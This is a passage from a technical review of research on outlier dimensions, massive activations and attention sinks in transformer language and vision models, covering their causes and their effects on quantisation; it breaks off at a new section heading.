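These papers treated outliers mainly as a puzzle about representations, but outliers also stopped engineers from making models cheaper to run. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) stored BERT's weights and activations in 8 bits. The model's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, fell from 83.06 to 71.03. On one task with two possible answers, accuracy dropped from 92 to 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

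They then quantised the weights and activations separately. Quantising only the weights to 8 bits did no damage (the average was 83.23), but quantising only the activations lowered the average to 70.25. They also tried quantising all activations except those at one place in the network. Leaving the residual stream unquantised after each feed-forward block raised accuracy on a sentence-comparison task from 43 to 83 per cent, and doing so in just two late layers worked nearly as well. In those layers, a few dimensions had extreme values, mostly on SEP tokens.

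The following year, Dettmers and colleagues met the problem in much larger models while developing LLM.int8(). They described dimensions with values up to 20 times as large as those in any other, and thought outliers become systematic only in models with around 7 billion parameters. Later experiments found many outliers in much smaller models. Elhage and colleagues' 2023 study of privileged bases applied Dettmers's threshold, an absolute value above 6, to a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions exceeded it somewhere in the test text. This mattered for research because a model of that size is small enough to retrain to test an explanation.

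### Extreme values from inactive heads

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced the extreme values to attention heads that perform a no-op by putting their weight on tokens such as SEP. They counted outliers, defined as activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, at the output of two late feed-forward blocks in BERT, and found over 97 per cent of them on SEP, full stops and commas. By this count, yet another dimension, 180, had the most outliers. Its corresponding attention head put almost all its weight on the same tokens, whose value vectors were small.

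Their explanation starts from softmax. To do nearly nothing, a head has to score the SEP token far above the others. If 127 other tokens all have the same score, a lead of about 9.4 leaves them 1 per cent of the weight in total, and a lead of about 14 leaves them 0.01 per cent. The head computes these scores from normalised hidden states, and normalisation shrinks extreme values, so the previous feed-forward block has to produce very large ones to create such a lead. Softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training can always reduce the remaining weight a little by making the lead, and with it the activation, even larger.

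If this is right, the extreme values should disappear once a head can reach zero without them. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two ways of allowing this. One was a gate on each head's output. The other was clipped softmax, which stretches the ordinary attention weights a and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

a′ = clip((ζ − γ) · a + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention equally over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008, so its output is zero.

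They trained BERT and a small model from OPT, a GPT-style family, with each method.

| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Ordinary | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
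| OPT-125M | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |

For BERT, both changes removed most of the problem without reducing accuracy, which strongly supports the explanation. Clipped softmax failed on OPT, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. A fixed cut-off may suit GPT-style models less well because their first tokens have only a few others to draw on, whereas every token in BERT draws on the whole text. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) presents a modified version that works for GPT-style models. Gating worked on both BERT and OPT, but less completely as models grew. In an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far above the unquantised value of 12.

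The benefit of gates also depends on the training settings. He, Noci and colleagues (*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, 2024) retrained the small gated OPT model without dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. The model became more accurate, but its average kurtosis rose from 4.5 to 28.8, and quantising it to 8 bits raised its perplexity by 3.6 instead of 0.6. (Their version of kurtosis is 1 when all dimensions are equally large, so these figures are not comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.) Gates therefore remove one cause of extreme values but leave at least one other.

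The no-op explanation probably concerns different values. The extremes that Bondarenko and colleagues counted occurred almost only on a few kinds of token, so they are more like massive activations than like the dimensions Luo and colleagues had found, which are extreme for nearly every token. The no-op explanation also doesn't show why the values should line up with a fixed dimension, since a head can compute the same scores from a large vector that points in any direction.

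### What Adam does to coordinates

The simplest way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in proportion to the gradient g. Most language models use Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, mᵢ, and of its square, vᵢ. The two rules are

SGD: change in wᵢ = −η gᵢ

Adam: change in wᵢ = −η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Since Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's own gradient, the direction of the step depends on the choice of coordinates.

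For example, suppose two weights have a gradient that is always (1, 0.1). SGD takes a step proportional to (1, 0.1). Adam divides each number by its own size, so its step is proportional to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.78, 0.64). Adam again takes a step of (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. SGD gives the same step in either system. So the argument that one can rotate the residual stream without changing anything holds for the finished model but not for training with Adam.

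Elhage and colleagues narrowed the search down to this step with a series of rotations. They first rotated the residual stream of a trained model and adjusted the matrices to match. The loss barely changed, so the model did not need its large values to be in particular dimensions. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. In the stream, kurtosis was almost exactly 3, the value expected when no dimension is special. In the coordinates used by the blocks and the optimiser, the tails were as heavy as in an ordinary model. When every block had its own rotation, the heavy tails nearly disappeared there too, which suggests that many layers must share coordinates for large outliers to build up.

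This suggested that Adam was the cause but didn't test it. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model with 12 million parameters, trained on children's stories, developed outlier dimensions with Adam and had no privileged basis with SGD. The Adam version took less than 15 minutes to train on a single graphics processor.

SGD usually trains language models worse than Adam, so this comparison could have the same weakness as the RoBERTa model without position vectors. Kaul and colleagues addressed this by training GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with five optimisers. RMSProp keeps only Adam's average of squared gradients, and SGD with momentum uses a running average of past gradients. Their own method, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back.

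| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Plain SGD produced a worse model, but SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam and still had almost no outliers, so poor training cannot explain their absence. OrthoAdam is a better-controlled comparison because it trains for the same time as Adam, reaches nearly the same perplexity, and differs only in the coordinates it uses.

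He and colleagues got a similar result with SOAP, an optimiser that also runs Adam in rotated coordinates but derives the rotation from the gradients. In an ordinary small OPT model, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61 to 5. Perplexity fell from 59 to 16.4 with 8-bit quantisation and from 15.4 to 14.8 without it.

### Several causes at once

Kaul and colleagues conclude that softmax causes attention to the first token, that the optimiser causes outlier dimensions, and that the two phenomena are unrelated. Their experiments on GPT-2 largely support this. They combined the softmax-off-by-one formula with OrthoAdam and measured kurtosis separately for the first token and the rest. The last column gives the share of cases, across all heads and tokens, in which the first token received the most attention.

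| GPT-2, 130 million parameters | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token attended to most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, Adam | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Softmax off by one, Adam | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| Ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Softmax off by one, OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 2% |

Changing softmax reduced the extreme values on the first token but did not change those on other tokens. Changing the optimiser mainly reduced the ones on other tokens. This supports treating the two kinds of extreme value separately and applying the no-op explanation to those on the first token.

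But the separation does not hold in their other results. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis for tokens after the first, which was 169.5 compared with 170 for Adam. It fell to 7 only when they changed softmax as well. In a further GPT-2 test, combining OrthoAdam, softmax off by one and a normalisation step with a single learned scale gave a kurtosis of 3. Going back to ordinary softmax raised it to 323, and going back to a separate scale for each dimension raised it to 381.

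That last figure affects an earlier conclusion by Elhage and colleagues, who ruled out normalisation because outliers persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single scale. But they trained with Adam, which can produce outliers by itself. If two parts of the system can each tie a large value to a dimension, removing only one may have no visible effect. The optimiser is therefore a well-tested cause of the alignment in models trained with Adam, though other causes are possible.

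He and colleagues reduced outliers without changing the optimiser. They removed the normalisation steps before each block, scaled down what each block adds to the residual stream, and limited attention scores by normalising queries and keys. At 7 billion parameters, an ordinary model trained with Adam had an average kurtosis above 600. Their version stayed below 10 and predicted text equally well, though they trained both models on only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model gets.

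A model can have low kurtosis and still use a large value, because kurtosis no longer detects the value once a rotation spreads it evenly over all dimensions. This happened in the residual stream of the rotated model that Elhage and colleagues trained. For quantisation, spreading the value out works as well as removing it. But an explanation based on rotation accounts only for the value's alignment with particular dimensions, and leaves open why the network represents something so large.

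He and colleagues link the size to how similar the tokens are. Let X be a table of hidden states with n tokens as rows and d dimensions as columns, scaled so that the average squared value is 1. Then

n²d · kurtosis + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σₐ,ᵦ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ²

The right side is large when the hidden states of different tokens resemble one another. Then either a few dimensions hold most of the total size, which raises the kurtosis, or many dimensions vary together, which raises the second term. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis rose above 1,000 also had an average token similarity above 0.8. The equation doesn't show which is the cause, since outliers also make tokens look alike, as Timkey and van Schijndel had found. But He and colleagues also found that the link depends on whether the optimiser treats each weight separately. That fits a two-step account in which something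 gives all tokens a large common component, and Adam then concentrates it in a few dimensions.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that the large component lets the network turn a token's signal down, because an extreme value makes normalisation shrink all the others. If so, a network that can rescale directly should not need the extreme value. The paper tests this by adding a learned gate to the normalisation step in a model with 24 billion parameters. Activations then stayed small throughout training. With a learned scale for each dimension before the normalisation instead, outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then faded, apparently because the learned scales took over their role. After quantisation to 4 bits, the model with gated normalisation lost 1.23 points, against 1.50 with gated attention and 2.76 with the learned scales. The training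 results support rescaling as one reason the values are so large.

### Outliers in the last layer

Dimensions with extreme values in the last layer can directly affect the scores for the next token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical absolute value was among the top 1 per cent of all values in the layer. Each model's last layer had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand dimensions, and most of them were not outliers in earlier layers.

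In Pythia-12B, an open model, setting the 36 outliers to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent and increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues instead zeroed the other 5,084 dimensions, the model predicted "the" for almost a third of the passages. It was still right 4.7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when they kept 36 random dimensions.

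Each token's score can be split into a part from the outliers and a part from all the other dimensions. When the model predicted a common word such as "the", the 36 outliers contributed about as much to its score as all the other dimensions together. When it predicted "States", the outliers still gave "the" just as large an advantage, but the other dimensions added enough to the score of "States" to outweigh it. The outliers thus act as a nearly constant bonus for common words, which the rest of the hidden state overrides when the context makes another word more likely.

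The outlier dimensions start boosting common words at a definite stage of training. After 500 steps, Pythia-12B already overused common words but had only one outlier dimension in its last layer. It had 22 after 3,000 steps and 38 after 4,000. From about then on, removing them reduced accuracy. By then the model was also predicting a much wider range of tokens. Macocco and colleagues suggest that moving the preference for common words into a few dimensions leaves the others free to respond to context.

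Puccetti and colleagues saw the opposite in BERT, where removing the outliers led to more common words. The two studies used different models and different definitions of an outlier, and Puccetti and colleagues removed outliers from every layer. Both link outliers to word frequency, but they may have studied dimensions with different functions.

Five of the eight models follow the pattern of Pythia-12B. In OPT-13B and Gemma 9B, removing the outliers reduced accuracy by less than half a point, because their contributions to the scores add up to almost nothing. Removing them from StableLM 12B reduced its accuracy from 49.4 to 30.2 per cent, yet the outliers in that model don't make any particular word more likely, and Macocco and colleagues have no explanation for what they do.

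## What are massive activations, and do they cause attention sinks?

Massive activations are extreme values that occur on only a few tokens, and they tend to appear on the same tokens as attention sinks. Some researchers have argued that massive activations cause the sinks, others that the sinks cause massive activations, and others that each can exist without the other.

### Four numbers in Llama-2-7B

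Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran Llama-2-7B on short sentences and looked at the hidden states in a middle layer. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations stood out. The four largest had absolute values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and they occurred only on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. The paper defines an activation as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

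The pattern varied between models. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token had massive activations, in dimensions 2100 and 4743. Mixtral also had them on words such as "and" and "of". In Llama-2-7B, the values appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Researchers had reported parts of this earlier. Timkey and van Schijndel had found activations of up to 3,000 in GPT-2, and Heimersheim and Turner found in 2023 that the first token's hidden state grows much faster than those of other tokens.

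Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the model continue as normal. Setting four of them to zero made perplexity too large to represent, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts left perplexity unchanged at 5.47 and accuracy almost unchanged at 68.94 per cent. The model therefore needs these values, but they carry almost no information about the text and work like a constant bias.

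Some models depend less on massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models and included the special opening token that the first study had left out. The table gives perplexity on WikiText for some of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
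| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Fixing the values at their average changed almost nothing in any of these models, which supports the idea that the values are constants. But Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell which models would break without them. Models in which the values jump early, stay flat and drop at the end tended to degrade most, though there were exceptions.

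### Giving the model a real bias

From layer 3 onwards, attention in Llama-2-7B concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues split each head's output into the part from these two tokens and the part from all the others. The part from the two tokens was nearly the same at every token, so it in effect added a constant to the head's output.

If the model uses massive activations to create this constant, it should not need them when it can learn the constant directly. The researchers therefore gave every head an extra learned key k′ and an extra learned value v′, which belong to no token:

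output = a′v′ + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The weight a′ comes from the score of k′, and all the weights still sum to one. Gu and colleagues' extra key works the same way, except that they fixed its value vector at zero.

They trained three GPT-2 models: an ordinary one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three predicted text equally well, but only the model with the extra keys and values had no massive activations.

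This remedy does not work in every model design. Owen and colleagues confirmed that it works in GPT-2, though the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra keys and values and 1,416 without them. Attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the opening token. An explicit bias can therefore replace massive activations in GPT-2, but the experiment does not explain why they persisted in the larger model.

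### Two phenomena under one name

Massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions, though the two are easy to confuse. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked for overlap using the definition of Dettmers and colleagues. A dimension qualified if its absolute values exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6 per cent of the tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. Llama-2-7B had 10 outlier dimensions and Llama-2-13B had 25. None contained the massive activations, which occur on far too few tokens to qualify.

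Whether massive activations and outlier dimensions overlap depends on whether one defines an outlier dimension by its activations or by its weights. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for dimensions with extreme normalisation weights. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues found such a weight in dimension 2100 of Llama-2-13B, which also holds a massive activation.

Later papers often treat outlier features and massive activations as the same thing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues credit Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations in language models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites the same work when it calls massive activations the main obstacle to low-precision computing. The distinction matters because fixing one may not fix the other. In Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, for example, rotating the optimiser's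 coordinates greatly reduced kurtosis on ordinary tokens but reduced it only slightly on the first token.

### How an early block produces the spike

In March 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations, which they call spikes, through Llama-2-7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first attention blocks apply the same matrix to it in every text. This turns its hidden state towards a particular direction, s. Of the 32,000 entries in the model's vocabulary, 31,887 produce a spike when they come first. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings hardly changed during training. The hidden states of full stops and line breaks can also turn towards s, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

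The feed-forward block of layer 2 then amplifies this direction. In Llama models, each neuron multiplies two numbers:

neuron i = SiLU(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

Here x is the normalised hidden state, gᵢ and uᵢ are learned weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. In the neurons responsible for the spike, gᵢ and uᵢ point in nearly the same direction, so the neuron roughly squares its input. The block's output in dimension k is then approximately

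outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)²

The factor λₖ is very large for only a few dimensions, and those dimensions share nearly the same s. This explains why the same dimensions always spike together and in fixed proportions. Squaring also explains why so few tokens are affected. If the first token reaches 2,600, a token that points a tenth as strongly towards s gets only 26.

The large factors come from a few unusually large weights in the matrix that returns the neurons' output to the residual stream. Yu and colleagues had already linked massive activations to such "super weights" in 2024. That year, Oh and colleagues found that disturbing the weights behind massive activations makes a model's performance collapse.

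The spike stays in the residual stream because the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those dimensions. The feed-forward block of layer 31 then removes the spike by adding values of nearly equal size and opposite sign.

The derivation of the square assumes that SiLU hardly changes its input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested this on six models and found it approximately true only of Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU shrank the input vector to 16 per cent of its original length. They derive the square differently, from the finding that one dimension of the block's input controls the spike in each model. In Llama-3.2-1B it is dimension 894, which was about 8.8 for the first token of one example, while every other dimension was below 2 in absolute value. When the controlling dimension is large, SiLU either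 reduces a neuron's input to nearly zero or leaves it almost unchanged. In the second case, the neuron multiplies two quantities that both grow with that dimension, so its output grows with the square.

To test this, Mao and colleagues gave the block random numbers instead of a real hidden state. Moving the largest number into dimension 894 produced a spike, while moving it into dimension 0 or 1742 did not. The quadratic step therefore seems to be general, even though the original derivation is not. Why one dimension acquires this role during training remains unexplained.

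The normalisation before the feed-forward block also contributes. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's values start to stand out after the normalisation step in layer 7. The largest learned scales in that step fall on dimensions where the first token is strong. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying.

### What normalisation leaves of the token

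Every later block receives a normalised copy of the hidden state. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that two of them have the values 2,600 and 1,500 and all the others have the value 0.2. RMSNorm divides every value by

√((2600² + 1500² + 4094 · 0.2²) / 4096) ≈ 46.9

With learned scales of one, the results are about 55, 32 and 0.004. An ordinary token with 0.2 in every dimension would come out as 1 everywhere. The spike therefore shrinks the first token's other values to less than half a per cent of their usual size, so texts that start with different words give the next block almost the same vector for that token.

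A head's key for the first token is then close to 55 times one row of its key matrix plus 32 times another, whatever the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a head can easily learn queries that point towards this fixed key, which makes the token a sink in that head. In heads without a sink, the queries are about as close to the ordinary keys as to the first token's key.

This is a plausible route from massive activations to sinks, and it fits the GPT-2 circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced. Researchers had to train models without this route to find out whether sinks could still form.

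### Separating spikes from sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, usually changing one thing at a time. They used Gu and colleagues' method to count the attention heads with a sink, and recorded the largest activation.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
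| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each number in a head's output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| The same gate, but fixed for all tokens | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss counted only from position 2,048 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
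| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation step after each block, before its output joins the residual stream:

h′ = h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))

This limits how much a single block can add. It cut the largest activation by 86 per cent, to 520, but barely changed the sinks. Since 520 may still count as massive, the variant with DynamicTanh, whose largest activation was only 92, is better evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations. DynamicTanh squashes each number separately, so one large value can't shrink the others. Models with it had more sinks than the ordinary model. Owen and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller model. There, DynamicTanh reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 47, and attention stayed concentrated, though less strongly.

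A massive activation on the first token is not enough to make most heads attend to it. In the runs on long contexts, when the training loss excluded prediction errors at the first 1,023 positions, far fewer heads had a sink, but the largest activation was ten times as high.

Gates removed both attention sinks and massive activations, as Qiu and colleagues' work on gated attention had suggested. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gates in Pythia-410M reduced sinks and lowered the largest activation from 643 to 157. Because gates affect both, these results do not show which depends on the other.

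Other runs show that the quadratic amplifier is not essential either. The largest activation was still 688 with a purely linear feed-forward block, and 637 in a model made only of attention blocks. In these models the values built up over many layers. Head size mattered more for sinks. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions instead of 32 heads of 128, only 11.0 per cent of heads had a sink. This fits the explanation based on keys, since a small head has fewer dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the others. However, perplexity also rose to 10.7.

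Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from the long-context runs that sinks mainly help heads to predict from nearby tokens and ignore distant ones. This is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' finding of almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token texts. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model learned only from the first 256 positions, which under a causal mask amounts to training on 256-token texts, 42.1 per cent of its heads had a sink. Barbero and colleagues' models had about 120 million parameters, so the difference may come from model size, but neither group tested this.

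### Do sinks make the spikes grow?

The normalisation account does not explain why the values become so large. If the two spikes in the example were 260 and 150 instead of 2,600 and 1,500, RMSNorm would still give about 55 and 32, with 0.04 everywhere else, so the next block would receive nearly the same input.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in training, where gradients travel backwards through the network. For the value vector of the first token, the gradient in one head is

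gradient at v₁ = Σₜ aₜ₁ gₜ

where aₜ₁ is the weight that token t gives to the first token, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. If hundreds of later tokens give the first token most of their attention, their gradients all accumulate there. In the models they measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

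A large hidden state shrinks this gradient during backpropagation, because RMSNorm divides gradients by roughly the same number as activations. In the example above, that number is 46.9 for the first token and 0.2 for an ordinary one. Massive activations would then keep the gradients reaching earlier layers at a reasonable size.

To test this, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradient by other means. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by

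|v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a learned constant for each head. The factor is small for short value vectors, such as a sink's, and close to one for long ones. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical gradient on the first token fell from 40 to 5.6 times the average for other early tokens. Massive activations became much smaller and the sinks remained. V-scale also changes what the head outputs, so the researchers trained a control in which the outputs were calculated as usual and only the gradients were different. It had the same effect. This is strong evidence that gradients caused by sinks help to make massive activations grow, at least in Llama-style models.

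McClendon and colleagues support part of this explanation. They removed large dimensions one at a time and found that the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the overall size of the first token's hidden state, with no special role for the largest dimension. But the need for a large hidden state sets only a minimum size. They conclude that growth beyond it is limited by weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. In a model with 51 million parameters, the peak value of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so four times as much decay roughly halved the peak. Similarly, in the 7-billion-parameter runs, the largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it.

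The dimensions involved are a matter of chance. Three versions of Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds, had no dimension in common among their top three. In the standard version, the top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks cause massive activations in general. In the long-context runs, sinks became rarer while the largest activation increased, even though weaker sinks should have produced smaller gradients. This result is inconclusive because the gradient depends on the total attention to the first token, not on how many heads pass a threshold. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found massive activations in a simple network that reads handwritten digits and has no attention. Sinks can't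 be the cause there, though the values in such small networks may have little in common with those in a large language model beyond standing out from the rest.

### Other proposed functions

The size of the first token's hidden state also affects measurements of the whole text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed in 2025 that massive activations cause "compression valleys", middle layers where the hidden states seem to vary in very few directions (Fahradyan and colleagues summarise the argument). In the example with 2,600 and 1,500, the first token would account for 98 per cent of the total squared length in a text of 1,000 tokens. Almost any measure of variety that uses squared length would show a single dominant direction, even if the other 999 tokens still varied as much as before.

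*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) extends Barbero and colleagues' idea of over-mixing by proposing that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. In one test, the researchers fully suppressed the massive activations and removed the sink token's value vector, and the sink returned. This may mean that heads can use a token as a sink only if attending to it has little effect on their output, and that massive activations are one way to ensure this. Gu and colleagues' experiments with fixed value vectors also suggested this.

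Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations make a network more stable by moving the hidden state away from the points at which neurons switch on or off, so that a small change in the input is less likely to flip them. They tested a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare against adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to alter the prediction. In the unmodified model, 59.4 per cent of predictions survived the attack. After the researchers zeroed the four largest activations, only 2.0 per cent did, compared with 57.3 per cent after they zeroed four random ones. But zeroing the largest activations also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 63.5 to 26.0 per cent, so general damage to the model may explain much of the instability.

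### Which causal claims conflict

Sun, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens where they occur, and Shi, Wang and colleagues likewise trace sinks to the layer where massive activations appear. Chen and colleagues argue that sinks cause massive activations. Both could be true if massive activations cause sinks when a trained model processes text, and sinks cause massive activations during training. A sink could put pressure on the first token's gradients, the token's values could grow in response, and later heads could come to use those values to locate the sink.

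Models trained with sandwich normalisation and DynamicTanh had sinks without massive activations, which conflicts with the stronger claim that sinks require them. But those runs do not show that massive activations are irrelevant to sinks in ordinary models, because training may produce sinks through massive activations when that is possible and through another mechanism when it is not.

Experiments on trained models suggest that massive activations contribute to attention sinks, but how much varies widely. Mao and colleagues overwrote dimension 894 for the first token of ten sentences in Llama-3.2-1B. This removed the spike and reduced average attention to the first token in the next layer from 89 to 46 per cent. Some of the remaining attention is expected, since an equal split would give the first token 29 per cent in a ten-token sentence. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' test on GPT-2, ignoring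 the three large dimensions reduced attention to the first position by about a third.

McClendon and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Pythia-410M, where removing the three largest dimensions lowered attention to the sink by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they tested the model after 16,000 training steps, when these dimensions held 55 per cent of the token's squared length. By the end of training they held 99 per cent, so removing them might have a larger effect on the finished model.

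The order in which massive activations and sinks appear is consistent with the activations contributing to the sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. The link is weaker in models that replace some attention layers with linear attention, a variant that takes less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that in those models the token with the largest activation changes more often from layer to layer, and sink tokens rank lower and less consistently by activation size.

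## Which other anomalies were followed up?

Researchers found the explanations for three smaller anomalies in very different ways. An image model failed at a task that its predecessor did well, a few odd strings made GPT-3 behave abnormally, and a language model could still do a task after researchers removed the parts that seemed responsible for it.

### Bright patches in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each one as a token. As in BERT, every token can draw on every other, and a CLS token summarises the whole input. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated why LOST, a method for finding objects in photographs without labelled examples, worked well with a vision transformer called DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2, even though DINOv2 did well at other tasks that need local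 detail. Maps of the CLS token's attention in DINOv2 showed isolated bright spots, often on plain background. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, which were trained with other methods, also had these spots, but DINO did not.

The patches at these spots had unusually long hidden states, with length measured as the square root of the sum of the squared values. In the largest DINOv2, most patches had hidden states with a length below 100, but 2.37 per cent had a length above 150. The patches with long hidden states began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found these patches only in the three largest.

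Bright patches usually looked much like their neighbours, so the model could discard their content without losing much information, and it apparently did. A linear classifier given the final hidden state of an ordinary patch could identify the patch's position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for bright patches. But bright patches carried more information about the image as a whole. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that received a single token from each image.

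| Token | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Aircraft types | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| Bright patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store and process information about the whole image. If so, a model should stop reusing these patches once it has other tokens for this purpose. They retrained all three kinds of model with four extra learned tokens, called registers, and discarded the registers' final hidden states. The bright patches disappeared. With DINOv2, LOST correctly located an object in 55.4 per cent of the images in one collection, up from 35.3 per cent. With OpenCLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent.

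The retrained models differed only in the registers, so the disappearance of the bright patches is good evidence that the models need some spare tokens. It is weaker evidence for what the models use those tokens for, because the patches would also disappear if the registers served some other purpose.

### Stored information or a constant?

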